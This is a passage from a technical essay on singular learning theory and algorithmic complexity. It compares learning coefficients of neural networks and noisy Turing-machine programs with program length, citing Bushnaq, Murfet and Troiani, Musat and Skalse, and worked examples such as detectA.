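Flat directions in weight space work in much the same way. Suppose the loss is w₁², as in the trough, and a computer stores each of the two weights in 16 bits. The second weight doesn't affect the loss, so its 16 bits can take any values. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the near-optimal set has a prior mass of 0.01, which fixes about 6.6 bits of the first weight. That leaves about 25 of the 32 bits unconstrained.

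The comparison is inexact because a program of C bits fixes C bits at any tolerance, while the number of bits fixed in the trough rises as the tolerance falls, at a rate set by λ. A program's length therefore corresponds to −log₂ V(ε), the total number of bits fixed at tolerance ε, and not to λ.

### Programs with limited time and memory

Bushnaq first adapts Solomonoff's bound to the usual setting of machine learning. A learner receives an input, predicts a label that is either 0 or 1, sees the correct label and updates its weights on the programs. A program μ sets the probabilities of the labels. If μ fits into T bits, then

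total expected log loss ≤ C(μ) + total entropy of the labels,

with everything in bits. The entropy is the loss of μ itself, so the learner wastes at most C(μ) bits. The inputs can come from anywhere, and their distribution can change at any time.

This learner is still uncomputable, because some programs never stop. Bushnaq therefore halts every program after t steps and gives it only s cells of memory. The source μ may need more than that, but for any program μ* that runs within these limits,

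total expected log loss ≤ C(μ*) + total entropy of the labels + total KL divergence of μ* from μ.

For example, suppose a 10,000-bit program predicts the labels with a waste of 0.01 bits per label. Over a million labels, the learner wastes at most 20,000 bits, 10,000 from finding the program and 10,000 from the program's own errors.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, changing the universal machine adds only the length of an interpreter to the bound, but the new machine needs memory proportional to s and time proportional to t·log t. Bushnaq expects that none of the argument so far is new. It prepares for the same argument with weights in place of programs.

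### The bound for networks

Let the prior be uniform over a cube in weight space. Choose any setting w* as a reference, and a tolerance ε. Collect all settings whose log₂ probabilities for both labels stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input, and define

C(w*, ε) = log₂(volume of the cube / volume of this region).

Bushnaq's bound says that after N labels

total expected log loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + N·ε + total expected log loss of w*.

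The proof uses the learner's total log loss, which is −log₂ of the evidence. The evidence is the average, over the cube, of the probability that each setting gives to all the labels. Counting settings outside the region as zero can only lower this average. Inside the region, every setting gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. The evidence is therefore at least 2^(−C) · 2^(−N·ε) times the probability that w* gives to all the labels, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

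This is the two-part argument from the section on description length, without the large-sample limit. It holds for every N, w* and ε, and unlike the PAC-Bayes theorem with λ, it does not need independent data.

A coin with a uniform prior on its bias shows how tight the bound is. If the coin is fair, the region around a bias of ½ has width 0.69·ε for a tolerance of ε, and the best tolerance for a million tosses is about 1.4 · 10⁻⁶.

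| | Excess log loss after a million tosses (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bushnaq's bound, with the best ε | 21.4 |
| The same argument with a KL tolerance | 10.7 |
| Actual expected value | 8.9 |

The first bound grows like log₂ N, but the actual excess grows like ½·log₂ N. The bound is loose because it counts an extra loss of ε for every label. A bias slightly above ½ gives tails less probability and heads more, and the effects on the log loss nearly cancel on average. If w* matches the source, one can define the region by a KL divergence of at most ε on every input and average the log loss over the region, as PAC-Bayes proofs do. This gives the factor of ½ and still doesn't require independent data.

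### Every input or the average input

The volume V(ε) that defines λ also measures a region of settings that predict nearly equally well, but Bushnaq lists how it differs from C(w*, ε). V(ε) compares each setting with the true source, while C(w*, ε) compares it with the reference w*. More importantly, V(ε) averages the divergence over the distribution of the training inputs, while C(w*, ε) requires a close match on every input.

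His example is a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors and then applied to pictures of animals indoors. A minimal version has two weights between −1 and 1 and gives label 1 with probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the logistic function. The first input x₁ is 1 or −1, and x₂ is 0 outdoors and 1 indoors. The reference has both weights at zero. With ε = 0.001, it takes 9.5 bits to specify the region that matches the reference on outdoor pictures, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is 0. It takes 20 bits to specify the region that matches it on all pictures. λ is 1/2 if the training data are all outdoors and 1 if they include both kinds.

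Bushnaq suggests leaving out inputs that the learner will certainly never receive, since this can enlarge the region and tighten the bound. If w* matches the source, every setting that stays within ε on all inputs also has an average divergence of at most ε. The region that defines C(w*, ε) therefore lies inside the one that defines V(ε), so C(w*, ε) is at least as large as −log₂ V(ε), although Bushnaq writes that it would presumably tend to be smaller.

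He leaves open whether C(w*, ε) grows like λ′·log₂(1/ε) for some λ′, and whether SGLD could estimate it. For the coin, C(w*, ε) does grow this way, with λ′ = 1, which is twice the learning coefficient.

The bound holds under distribution shift only for a learner that keeps updating on new labels. Suppose the true weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = ½, and a learner sees a million outdoor pictures followed by a million indoor ones. The outdoor pictures contain no information about w₂, so the first indoor predictions are no better than guessing. If the learner keeps receiving labels, it soon learns w₂, and the bound limits its total waste over all two million pictures to about 42 bits. But if it stops learning when the indoor pictures begin, it wastes 0.044 bits on each of them, or 44,000 bits in total. The bound therefore guarantees that a Bayesian learner adapts with little total waste, but not that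 a trained network with fixed weights will work in a new setting, which is what people usually mean by generalising out of distribution.

### Translating between networks and programs

The two bounds have the same form, so Bushnaq asks whether one can switch between networks and programs as one switches between programming languages, at a constant cost. This takes two conjectures:

1. A learner that uses programs with limited time and memory predicts nearly as well as any setting w* of a network. The extra cost is C(w*, ε), plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus a small amount per label for limited precision.
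2. A Bayesian learner that uses a network predicts nearly as well as any such program μ*. The extra cost is C(μ*), plus the number of bits it takes to specify a universal machine in the network's weights, plus ε per label.

Bushnaq thinks something like the first is true, because a computer can simulate a network to any precision. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) have since proved a version of it for full Solomonoff induction, without limits on time or memory. Their model gives probabilities to bit strings of a fixed length. These probabilities must be computable, never fall below some positive constant, and not change too fast with the weights.

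The difficulty is that a program cannot pick a random real number and then use it, since that would mean reading infinitely many bits before printing anything. Rounding to a fixed grid doesn't work either, because the small error in each prediction adds up as n grows. Their program therefore rounds more and more finely as it runs. It begins with the whole weight space, repeatedly chooses a smaller cell inside the current one according to the prior, and draws the next string from the model at the centre of the current cell. In one of their examples, the sides of the cells at the first four steps are 1, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 of the original length. The error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t², and

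1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 nats,

so the program gives every string the same probability as the model's evidence, up to a factor of about 5.

Because this is one of the programs in the sum for M, the code length −log M(data) exceeds the free energy by at most a constant. For independent data that meet Watanabe's conditions, it follows that

−log M(data) ≤ n · Lₙ(w₀) + λ · log n − (m−1) · log log n + a bounded term,

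where w₀ is a best setting. The description of the model goes into the bounded term, and the learning coefficient multiplies log n.

This is only an upper bound, and often a loose one. If some program of K bits computes the true distribution, M uses at most about K extra bits however large n is. With λ = 50 and K = 1,000, the term λ·log₂ n passes 1,000 bits at about a million samples, and beyond that it no longer describes Solomonoff induction. The excess can keep growing logarithmically only if no program computes the true distribution exactly, for instance because the distribution depends on a bias whose digits no program can generate. So Troiani and Murfet have shown that inference over programs does at least as well as Bayesian learning with a singular model, but not that small λ corresponds to short programs.

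We would learn more about networks from the second conjecture if it were true, but Bushnaq thinks it is false in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with real parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves like one over programs. The parity function is a more concrete reason for doubt. In the networks of Mingard's thesis, parity has very little prior mass because its DNF expression is long. That expression grows from 64 terms with 7 inputs to 524,288 with 20, while the program for parity hardly changes. No constant translation overhead could account for that gap as the number of inputs grows.

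Bushnaq first expected the conjecture to hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write out intermediate steps. He then tried and failed to prove it for such transformers. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he explains the obstacle using a network that stores each bit of a program in one ReLU neuron. If the program is short, many neurons are left over, and a very negative bias keeps each one inactive. Its other weights can then take almost any value, but the bias must stay very negative, whereas the unused bits of a program can take any value.

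Suppose a neuron stays silent only if its bias lies in the lowest quarter of its range. Each unused neuron then takes two bits to specify, so a thousand of them take 2,000 bits, even if the program has only 100. Bushnaq's constructions kept giving a factor greater than 1 in front of C(μ*). With a factor of 2, the network could need 20,000 bits for a source with a 10,000-bit program. This gap would grow with the length of the program, whereas an interpreter adds a fixed number of bits.

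One commenter suggested recurrent networks, whose hidden state resembles the machine's memory, but Bushnaq had not tried them. The commenter also asked whether using every weight to store part of the program would avoid the problem. Bushnaq agreed that this would work if every bit of every weight, apart from the weights that simulate the machine, held a bit of the program, but thought it might be even harder. Storing the program inefficiently would also work, as long as the leftover bits of the weights are free to vary.

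Some evidence suggests that a weaker form of the conjecture could hold. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that wide feedforward networks devote disproportionately large regions of weight space to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. A narrow network resembles a small circuit, but a short program can run for a very long time and may need a huge circuit to do the same work. A preference for small circuits therefore does not imply a preference for short programs, and Ebtekar and colleagues write that it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs.

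### Weight norm and program length

One theorem closely connects networks to Kolmogorov complexity, but it concerns the size of the weights instead of volume. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly. Each pass adds one position to its context, so its memory can grow without limit. One neuron controls when the network outputs a symbol and another controls when it stops. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine.

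Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and lie between −M and M, where M is now a fixed limit on the weights. Real-valued weights would allow a network to store infinitely much information in a single number. For a function f from strings to strings, let N(f) be the smallest value of Σ|w|^p over all such networks that compute f, with p at least 1. For p = 2 this is the squared norm that weight decay, a standard training method that keeps shrinking the weights, pushes down. The theorem says that

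N(f) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof relies on counting nonzero weights. Each one adds at least δ^p to the sum, and its value can hold only a fixed number of bits. Its position can hold more, because specifying one place among many zeros takes many bits.

The lower bound comes from encoding the network as a program. If a network with k nonzero weights computes f, we can remove the neurons that receive no input and record the position of each remaining weight in about log₂ k bits. A program of about k·log₂ k bits can therefore simulate the network, so K(f) cannot be much larger than k·log₂ k, and k is at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

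The upper bound comes from a network that stores the shortest program for f, which is n bits long, in the pattern of zeros in a square block of weights. The block has about n/(log₂ n)² rows and as many columns, and each nonzero weight equals δ. Two counters, which need few additional weights, scan the block entry by entry, and the network then runs the program on a simulated universal machine. For large n, the network has about n/log₂ n nonzero weights, which matches the lower bound.

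Convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but the block in the proof needs about 375,000 nonzero weights. For a billion bits, the construction still needs almost three times the limiting value. Other block sizes would need fewer weights, but the theorem gives little information about small functions.

Musat also shows that weight decay can act as a nearly ideal compressor. If the penalty strength suits the complexity of the task, the network with the lowest penalised loss compresses the data asymptotically as well as the best two-part code that describes f in K(f) bits. This result concerns the global optimum, and Musat says that the results do not cover training dynamics.

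The theorem concerns the norm of the weights, not degeneracy. In the trough, all settings with w₁ = 0 have the same local learning coefficient, but their norm ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the unused weight w₂. Minimizing the norm selects the one setting in which unused weights are zero, whereas the learning coefficient is small because unused weights can take other values.

Musat also asked whether random weights favour short programs, as a counterpart to the norm theorem, and got mostly negative answers. Suppose all weights are drawn independently from the same distribution and the network grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also does, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Defining a prior directly, with probability proportional to β^(−N(f)) for some β above 1, also fails. There are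 roughly 2^K functions with complexity K, and their probabilities shrink only like β^(−K/log₂ K), so the total is infinite for every β. Musat leaves open whether drawing weights independently from one distribution could still give a reasonable prior over programs.

### Simple in which language?

Even if some architecture satisfied the second conjecture, the meaning of that result would still depend on the choice of universal machine. As with Kolmogorov complexity, this choice matters little for long data but can determine the outcome for short data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the excess loss relative to any given machine by that machine's complexity on the chosen universal machine, and this complexity can be arbitrarily large.

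An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows why the choice of language matters when there are few data. An unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit these values, but at 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. Most people would choose f₁ because it is shorter to write. But in a language that has f₂ as a built-in function, f₂ is a single symbol and f₁ becomes f₂(x) − (x−4)(x−8)(x−11).

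The code-length rule implies that every predictor favours the strings that are short in its own code. Sterkenburg concludes that the claim that a learning method has a simplicity bias is almost empty unless one specifies the code. He adds that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limits on its resources.

He also doubts that the preference for short programs is what makes Solomonoff induction work. Its guarantee comes from giving every computable predictor some positive weight, and the proof holds for any such weights. Program length only determines the size of the constant in the bound for each predictor.

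Sterkenburg applies this to the seven-input experiments of Mingard and colleagues. He finds it interesting that a network's prior resembles the Lempel-Ziv compressor's distribution, but he doesn't accept that this makes the network's prior a stand-in for a universal prior. He thinks the useful next step is to ask which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any prior can count as a simplicity bias, but defend Solomonoff induction by giving the machine access to a store of background information q, such as a snapshot of the internet. A program is then short if it is easy to write for someone who has q. The text of *Hamlet* takes many bits to print from nothing, but little more than a short download command if q contains it. The paper proves that another predictor can beat induction with q by at most the information about the data that its code contains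 and q lacks, plus a constant. This makes the choice of programming language harmless if q contains interpreters for the useful languages, but the choice of q now matters in the way the choice of machine did before.

This freedom can make the second conjecture trivial. If the universal machine's programs are the network's own weight settings, then the length of a program is C(w*, ε) by definition, and the network favours short programs whatever its architecture. The conjecture is a substantive claim about networks only if the machine is an ordinary one, chosen without looking at the network, and specifying it in the weights takes few bits compared with the programs in question.

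## Are degenerate solutions short programs?

A solution that leaves part of its model unused is degenerate, because the unused part can vary without changing the predictions. Short programs leave more of the model unused, so they tend to have a small learning coefficient λ. But λ also falls when a program can recover from its own errors, which usually takes extra instructions. So in a model whose parameters encode programs, a longer program can be more degenerate than a shorter one.

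### Unused parameters in ReLU networks

A parameter in which the loss is quadratic adds ½ to λ, and a parameter with no effect adds nothing. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) uses this to bound the free energy of deep ReLU networks that are larger than they need to be. Suppose a smaller network with N* layers generated the data, and let H*ₖ be the number of units in its k-th layer, with the inputs as layer 1. The average free energy of the large network is then at most n·S + λ̄·log n plus a constant, where S is the entropy of the true distribution and

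λ̄ = ½ · Σ H*ₖ · (H*ₖ₋₁ + 1), summed over k from 2 to N*.

Each unit in layer k has one bias and one weight for each unit in the previous layer, so λ̄ is half the number of parameters in the smaller network. λ̄ does not depend on the size of the large network.

The proof constructs a parameter setting of the large network that computes the same function. In each surplus layer, some units copy the outputs of the previous layer and add a constant that keeps them positive, so that the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The other units output zero. The last layer then subtracts the constants.

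For example, a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, so λ̄ is 30.5. A network with 1,000 hidden units fitted to the small network's data has 12,001 parameters, and its BIC penalty would be half of that, about 6,000, times the natural log of the sample size. The bound of 30.5 is not tight, because each ReLU unit in the small network also has a rescaling symmetry, which removes one more dimension per hidden unit and brings λ down to at most 28.

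The surplus units do affect the constant. If a given unit is silent in a quarter of the prior, as in the previous section's example, silencing all 995 surplus units adds about 1,380 nats to it, while 30.5·log n is only 421 nats at a million samples.

The paper also gives a formula with the extra term ½·H*₃·(H₂ − H*₂), where H₂ is the width of the large network's first hidden layer. This is half the number of weights from the surplus units in that layer to the units that matter in the next. One would expect this term if the inputs are unbounded, because a negative bias alone then cannot turn a unit off on every input, so its outgoing weights have to be close to zero. In the example, the term would add 497.5 to the bound.

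These results connect a small λ to a small network, which, as the previous section noted, is not the same as a short program.

### Programs with reading errors

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) studies programs directly, using a statistical model whose parameters encode Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head over one square, and a current state. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

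Their main example, detectA, is the task of accepting a string of As and Bs if it contains an A and rejecting it otherwise. The following program does this with three symbols and two states. It starts in the state "reject" with the head over the first letter.

| State | Symbol read | Move | Next state | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | blank | stay | reject | blank |
| accept | blank | stay | accept | blank |
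| reject | A | stay | accept | A |
| accept | A | stay | accept | A |
| reject | B | right | reject | B |
| accept | B | stay | accept | B |

A universal machine runs such a program by looking up its rows on a separate tape. These programs are discrete, so there is no volume around them to measure. Clift and colleagues therefore replace every entry in the last three columns with a probability distribution over its possible values, and the universal machine draws a new sample each time it looks up an entry. An ordinary program is a corner of this space, where every distribution puts all its probability on one value. For detectA, each row has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the move, which gives 30 parameters in total.

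The model runs such a noisy program on an input string for a fixed number of steps and predicts the final state. With a uniform prior on the 30 parameters, Bayesian inference works as it does for any other model. This resembles Solomonoff induction, except that every program has a neighbourhood of slightly unreliable versions.

Clift and colleagues bound λ by the length of a program. If the model allows N symbols and M states, each row has M + N free probabilities. A program that uses only some of the symbols and states never causes the universal machine to use the remaining rows, so those can take any values. If r is the smallest number of rows in a program that solves the task, then

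λ ≤ ½ · (M + N) · r.

With ten symbols and ten states, the model has 100 rows and 2,000 parameters. The detectA program needs only six rows, so λ is at most 60, whereas a regular model with 2,000 parameters would have λ = 1,000. In the original version, with three symbols and two states, the program needs all six rows and the bound is 15, half the number of parameters.

The bound grows with the number of rows, but λ does not measure the program's length in bits. With M possible states, writing down the next state in an entry takes log₂ M bits. The same entry can add as much as (M − 1)/2 to λ, because each of the M − 1 wrong states needs a small probability. With 100 states, the entry takes about 6.6 bits to write down but can add as much as 49.5 to λ.

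The factor of ½ in the bound also assumes that the loss is quadratic near the solution. When the answers have no noise, a program that gives the wrong answer with a small probability p has a log loss of −log(1 − p), or about p, which is linear in p, and the proof gives a bound twice as large. An earlier section had the same problem with a coin that always lands heads, where the overhead was about log n instead of ½·log n.

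Clift and colleagues estimated λ from the rate at which the average loss rises with the temperature of the posterior. For detectA, they used datasets of 200 strings, ran the programs for ten steps and took 20,000 samples at each temperature. The estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 3.5. A regular model with the same number of parameters would have a λ of 15, half the parameter count. A second task, parityCheck, was to accept strings with equally many As and Bs. The estimates for its 240-parameter model were between 3.9 and 4.4, compared with 120 for a regular model.

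Clift and colleagues call these estimates rough and say that accurate ones would need much longer runs. The detectA estimates mostly fell as the maximum string length rose from seven letters to ten, perhaps partly because few of the examples were negative. The shortest strings had four letters, so only about 3% of random strings contained no A when the maximum was seven (about six of 200), and fewer than 2% when it was ten (about four of 200). A program that almost always accepts fits such data fairly well. The experiments probably show that λ is well below d/2, but not how far below.

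### What happens when one entry goes wrong

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, ask how λ depends on the way a program uses its entries. They trace how reading errors affect the output. An error syndrome is a record of which lookups in a run returned a wrong value, and which value each of them returned. Call a wrong value for a particular entry a misreading, and let wᵢ be the probability of misreading i. Its influence gᵢ(x) is the number of lookups in the run on input x at which this misreading alone would change the answer. The probability of a wrong answer on x is then

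p(x, w) = Σ gᵢ(x)·wᵢ + terms for two or more misreadings.

To make the loss quadratic, Murfet and Troiani mix a small amount μ of a fair coin toss into both the model's answers and the true ones. Close to a correct program, the excess loss then lies between two constant multiples of

H(w) = average over x of p(x, w)²,

so H has the same λ as the loss. Inserting the formula for p gives

H(w) ≈ Σ wᵢ·wⱼ · (average over x of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x)),

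summed over all i and j. The matrix of second derivatives of H, its Hessian, is therefore twice the matrix of these averages. It is invertible only if no influence function is a combination of the others, which means that every misreading affects the answers in its own way.

Murfet and Troiani calculate all 30 influences for the detectA program, running it for two steps on the six strings with one or two letters. Only six misreadings can change an answer on their own.

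| Misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank in reject: accept instead of reject | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A in reject: reject instead of accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A in accept: reject instead of accept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B in reject: accept instead of reject | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B in reject: stay instead of right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
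| B in reject: left instead of right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 2 in the fifth row comes from how the universal machine runs the program. In each step it compares the current symbol and state with all six rows in order, drawing new samples for each comparison. The last row that matches determines the next state, and if no row matches, the state stays the same. On the string BA, the program should move right after the B and find the A. If the universal machine samples "stay" when checking the row for A in reject, that row does not match, and the state remains reject. If it samples "stay" when checking the row for B in reject, that row matches too and replaces the correct answer with reject.

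The second misreading in the table and the last two affect only BA, so their influences are multiples of one another. The Hessian therefore has rank 4, and the excess loss rises more slowly than quadratically along the other 26 of the 30 dimensions.

### The learning coefficient of detectA

Half the rank is 2, but λ is larger because probabilities cannot be negative. Two of the flat directions raise the probability of one misreading and lower that of another so that their effects cancel. Murfet and Troiani point out that these directions lead outside the space of noisy programs. An ordinary program is at a corner of this space, where every misreading probability is zero and can only rise, so no effects cancel. All six probabilities in the table therefore have to be small, so λ is at least 3.

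Murfet and Troiani do not calculate λ for the whole program, but it can be calculated by hand. Two more misreadings matter, although neither changes the answer alone. The universal machine can misread the next state as reject in the row for a blank in accept, or in the row for B in accept. Suppose the string starts with an A, so that after one step the machine is in accept with an A under the head. In the second step, the row for B in accept can match only if the universal machine misreads what the program wrote or where the head moved. The answer changes only if it also misreads the next state in that row.

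The probability of this is a product of two small numbers. Such a product is small whenever either factor is, so it adds only ½ to λ, as with the cross in the first section. The row for a blank in accept adds another ½ through a product of three misreading probabilities. So λ = 6·½ + 2·½ = 4. λ cannot be larger, because if these eight probabilities are zero, the program classifies all six strings correctly whatever the other 22 are.

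This makes the parityCheck estimates look too low. A λ of about 4 would mean a program that matches As with Bs over 42 steps has no more effective parameters than one that classifies six short strings in two steps. Moreover, without smoothing, as in the 2021 model, the detectA program would have a λ of 8.

### Two programs for one function

Murfet and Troiani argue that two algorithms that compute the same function can have different geometries, and that the posterior can then distinguish them. They compare the program above with a second program for detectA, which Clift and colleagues had found by sampling. The second program erases the letters it reads and moves left once it has found an A. The comparison covers only one misreading, which has the same influence in both programs. The hand calculation also gives λ = 4 for the second program, since neither program ever leaves accept.

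A small change to the first program does produce a different λ. Suppose it enters accept when it reads a B in the reject state, and enters reject when it reads a blank or a B in the accept state. This changes only three next-state entries, and the program still classifies all six strings correctly after two steps. On BB, for example, it reads the first B, enters accept and moves right, then reads the second B and enters reject.

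Eight misreadings now change an answer on their own. Three others, all in the row for A in reject, are writing a blank, moving left and entering reject. They change an answer only if two of them occur in the same run or one occurs twice. The probability of a wrong answer grows like the square of each of their three probabilities, so H grows like the fourth power, and each of the three adds ¼ to λ.

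| Program | Rows | Misreadings that count ½ | Misreadings that count ¼ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in accept | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Passes through accept | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4.75 |

(In the first program, two of the eight are the ones that do damage only together with others.)

The programs have the same length and give the same answers, so the difference comes from how they use the rows. In the first program, every row for the accept state leads to accept, so after finding an A the machine gives the right answer almost regardless of what it reads next. In the second, the machine can be in accept without having found an A, so it has to read the next symbol correctly.

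Ignoring constants, the posterior odds in favour of the first program grow like n^0.75, which is about 32,000 at a million samples. Murfet and Troiani expect that the smaller terms in the free energy may also matter a lot for programs. The example uses only two steps and six strings, but it shows that neither a program's input-output behaviour nor its length determines λ.

### Longer programs with smaller learning coefficients

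The ¼ in the last example is the simplest case of error correction. Suppose a program gives the right answer on every input even if any C lookups go wrong. The formula for p then has no terms with C or fewer misreadings, so its lowest terms are products of C + 1 probabilities, and the lowest terms of H have 2(C + 1) factors. If all d probabilities are below about ε^(1/(2(C+1))), H is at most a constant times ε. This region has a volume of about ε^(d/(2(C+1))), and therefore

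λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

With C = 0, this is the usual d/2. With C = 1, every misreading counts at most ¼.

Suppose one program has six possible misreadings, and each affects the answers in its own way. Then λ = 3. A longer program has ten possible misreadings but still gives the right answers if only one of them occurs, so its λ is at most 10/4 = 2.5. The posterior odds in favour of the longer program grow at least as fast as √n. At a million samples, the odds are at least about 1,000 to 1 if the constant factors are equal.

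However, no program can survive every possible misreading. If the universal machine misreads the next state in the last step, no later step can repair it. Murfet and Troiani therefore choose a set of misreadings, assume that no others occur, and prove the bound only for this restricted model. So the numbers ten and six in the example count allowed misreadings, not table entries, since one entry can have several wrong values. In detectA, the 24 misreadings that are harmless on their own form such a set. The bound for the model restricted to them is 24/4 = 6, while the hand calculation gives 1, because most of the 24 have no effect in any combination.

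A program could correct errors by running the same rows three times and taking a majority vote. If d misreadings originally did damage alone, now two of the three runs have to go wrong, and these misreadings contribute d/4 instead of d/2. But the vote needs rows of its own. If k misreadings in these rows do damage alone, then

λ = d/4 + k/2.

This lowers λ if k is less than d/2. With d = 100 and k = 20, λ falls from 50 to 35. To lower λ for a program with d = 6, the vote would have to work with at most two critical misreadings, which is hardly possible. So error correction should matter more for large programs than for small ones. Error correction also takes more than three times as many steps, which is possible only if the model's fixed number of steps is large enough.

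### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani use the name structural Bayesianism for the view that Bayesian model selection rewards the internal structure of a program as well as its predictions. Their strongest support is a theorem that expresses every derivative of H at a program in terms of counts of error syndromes that change the answer. Structure that shows up in these counts therefore affects the geometry. They have no general definition of a program's structure, so they support the broader claim with examples.

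One example is a program that first sorts its inputs into two kinds and then handles each kind with separate rows. A misreading in the rows for one kind cannot affect inputs of the other. So if i and j are misreadings in rows for different kinds, gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x) is zero on every input, and the Hessian has a block of zeros.

But a block of zeros does not make λ smaller. Each separately used row adds as much to λ as it would if every input used it, and a row for rare inputs has a smaller penalty only through the constant term. If a misreading affects a fraction q of the inputs, its penalty over n samples is about ½·log(n·q) nats. For one input in 10,000 and a million samples, this is 2.3 nats, compared with 6.9 for a misreading that affects every input. So λ alone captures only part of what Murfet and Troiani mean by structure.

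### The choice of machine and of noise

Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant from one universal machine to another. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable result for the geometry, and doubt that a program has a geometry independent of the machine that runs it. Their example is a universal machine with a built-in table that recognises part of a program and returns its result at once. Misreadings in the skipped steps cannot affect the answer, so the geometry does not reflect how that part works.

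Their machine is not fully universal, because every program has to use the same fixed set of symbols and states, but this is enough to compare any finite number of programs. The number of steps is also fixed, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A program that normally stops may run forever after an error, so any fixed number of steps may miss some of its errors.

Smoothing the answers also affects λ. Murfet and Troiani suggest that μ could be too small for anyone to ever notice the extra noise in an experiment. But the loss is quadratic in p only when p is well below μ. If n is much smaller than 1/μ, the noise is undetectable, the loss behaves like p itself, and the penalty grows twice as fast with log n. The two programs above would then have effective learning coefficients of 8 and 9.5 instead of 4 and 4.75. Their order would be the same, but the asymptotic values apply only once there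 are enough samples to detect the noise.

For error correction, the most important choice is that the universal machine draws a new sample at every lookup. Murfet and Troiani get this rule by encoding the machine in linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, and interpreting each use of an uncertain entry as a separate draw. They say that one could also define the same noise directly, without the logic. Other ways of making programs continuous would often still give a small λ to programs with unused entries, but in general they would not connect the geometry to how a program works.

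Suppose instead that a misread entry stayed wrong for the whole run. Running the same rows three times would then repeat the mistake, and a vote among the results would not correct it. One could store three copies of each entry and take a majority vote among them. The probability of a wrong answer would then be proportional to w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃, and the three copies would together add ¾ to λ, compared with ½ for a single entry. So with persistent errors, a majority vote among copies makes a program less degenerate.

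A neural network resembles this second case more, because its weights keep the same values throughout a computation. A network can still absorb small errors in other ways, for instance if a later unit saturates and gives the same output for a range of inputs. Transformers also have backup heads, attention heads that take over when a researcher disables another head with the same job. This looks like error correction, but nobody has shown that training favours it, or that backup heads lower a network's local learning coefficient (LLC).

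## Does the theory show that trained networks prefer simple algorithms?

Murfet has met people who believe that singular learning theory already explains why neural networks find simple solutions that work on new data. That explanation combines four claims:

1. The Bayesian posterior favours solutions with a small learning coefficient λ.
2. Solutions with a small λ carry out simple algorithms.
3. Gradient training finds the solutions that the posterior favours.
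4. Simple algorithms make good predictions on new data.

Only the claim about the posterior is a theorem, and it holds only under certain conditions. The link between a small λ and a simple algorithm does not hold for singular models in general, so a proof for neural networks would have to use facts specific to them. The claims about training and new data are true in some settings and false in others.

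### What the posterior favours

The free energy formula implies that, among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours those with smaller λ if there are enough samples. With fewer samples, the offset in the volume law can outweigh the slope λ, so the posterior can favour a solution with larger λ. The formula also requires the loss to be analytic.

Joar Skalse's 2023 critique of the theory gives an example of what can go wrong without that condition. His loss is min(|w₁|, |w₂|), with both weights between −1 and 1. Like the loss of the cross, it is zero on both axes. But its near-optimal set consists of two strips of constant width, so the central square where both weights are smaller than 0.1 in absolute value contains about 10% of the set at any small tolerance. For the cross, the same square contains 42% of the near-optimal set at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and its share slowly approaches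 100% as the tolerance falls. The kinks in Skalse's loss prevent this concentration. ReLU networks have kinks too, so he doubts that the most singular points dominate their posteriors.

### Skalse's polynomial

Skalse's main objection is that nothing in the theory connects a small λ to a simple function. His example is a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = w₁x⁴ + w₂w₃x³ + w₄w₅w₆x² + w₇w₈w₉w₁₀x + w₁₁w₁₂w₁₃w₁₄w₁₅

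Suppose the only data point is f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would choose the constant function 1. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the smallest λ, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged, so the model prefers a complicated function.

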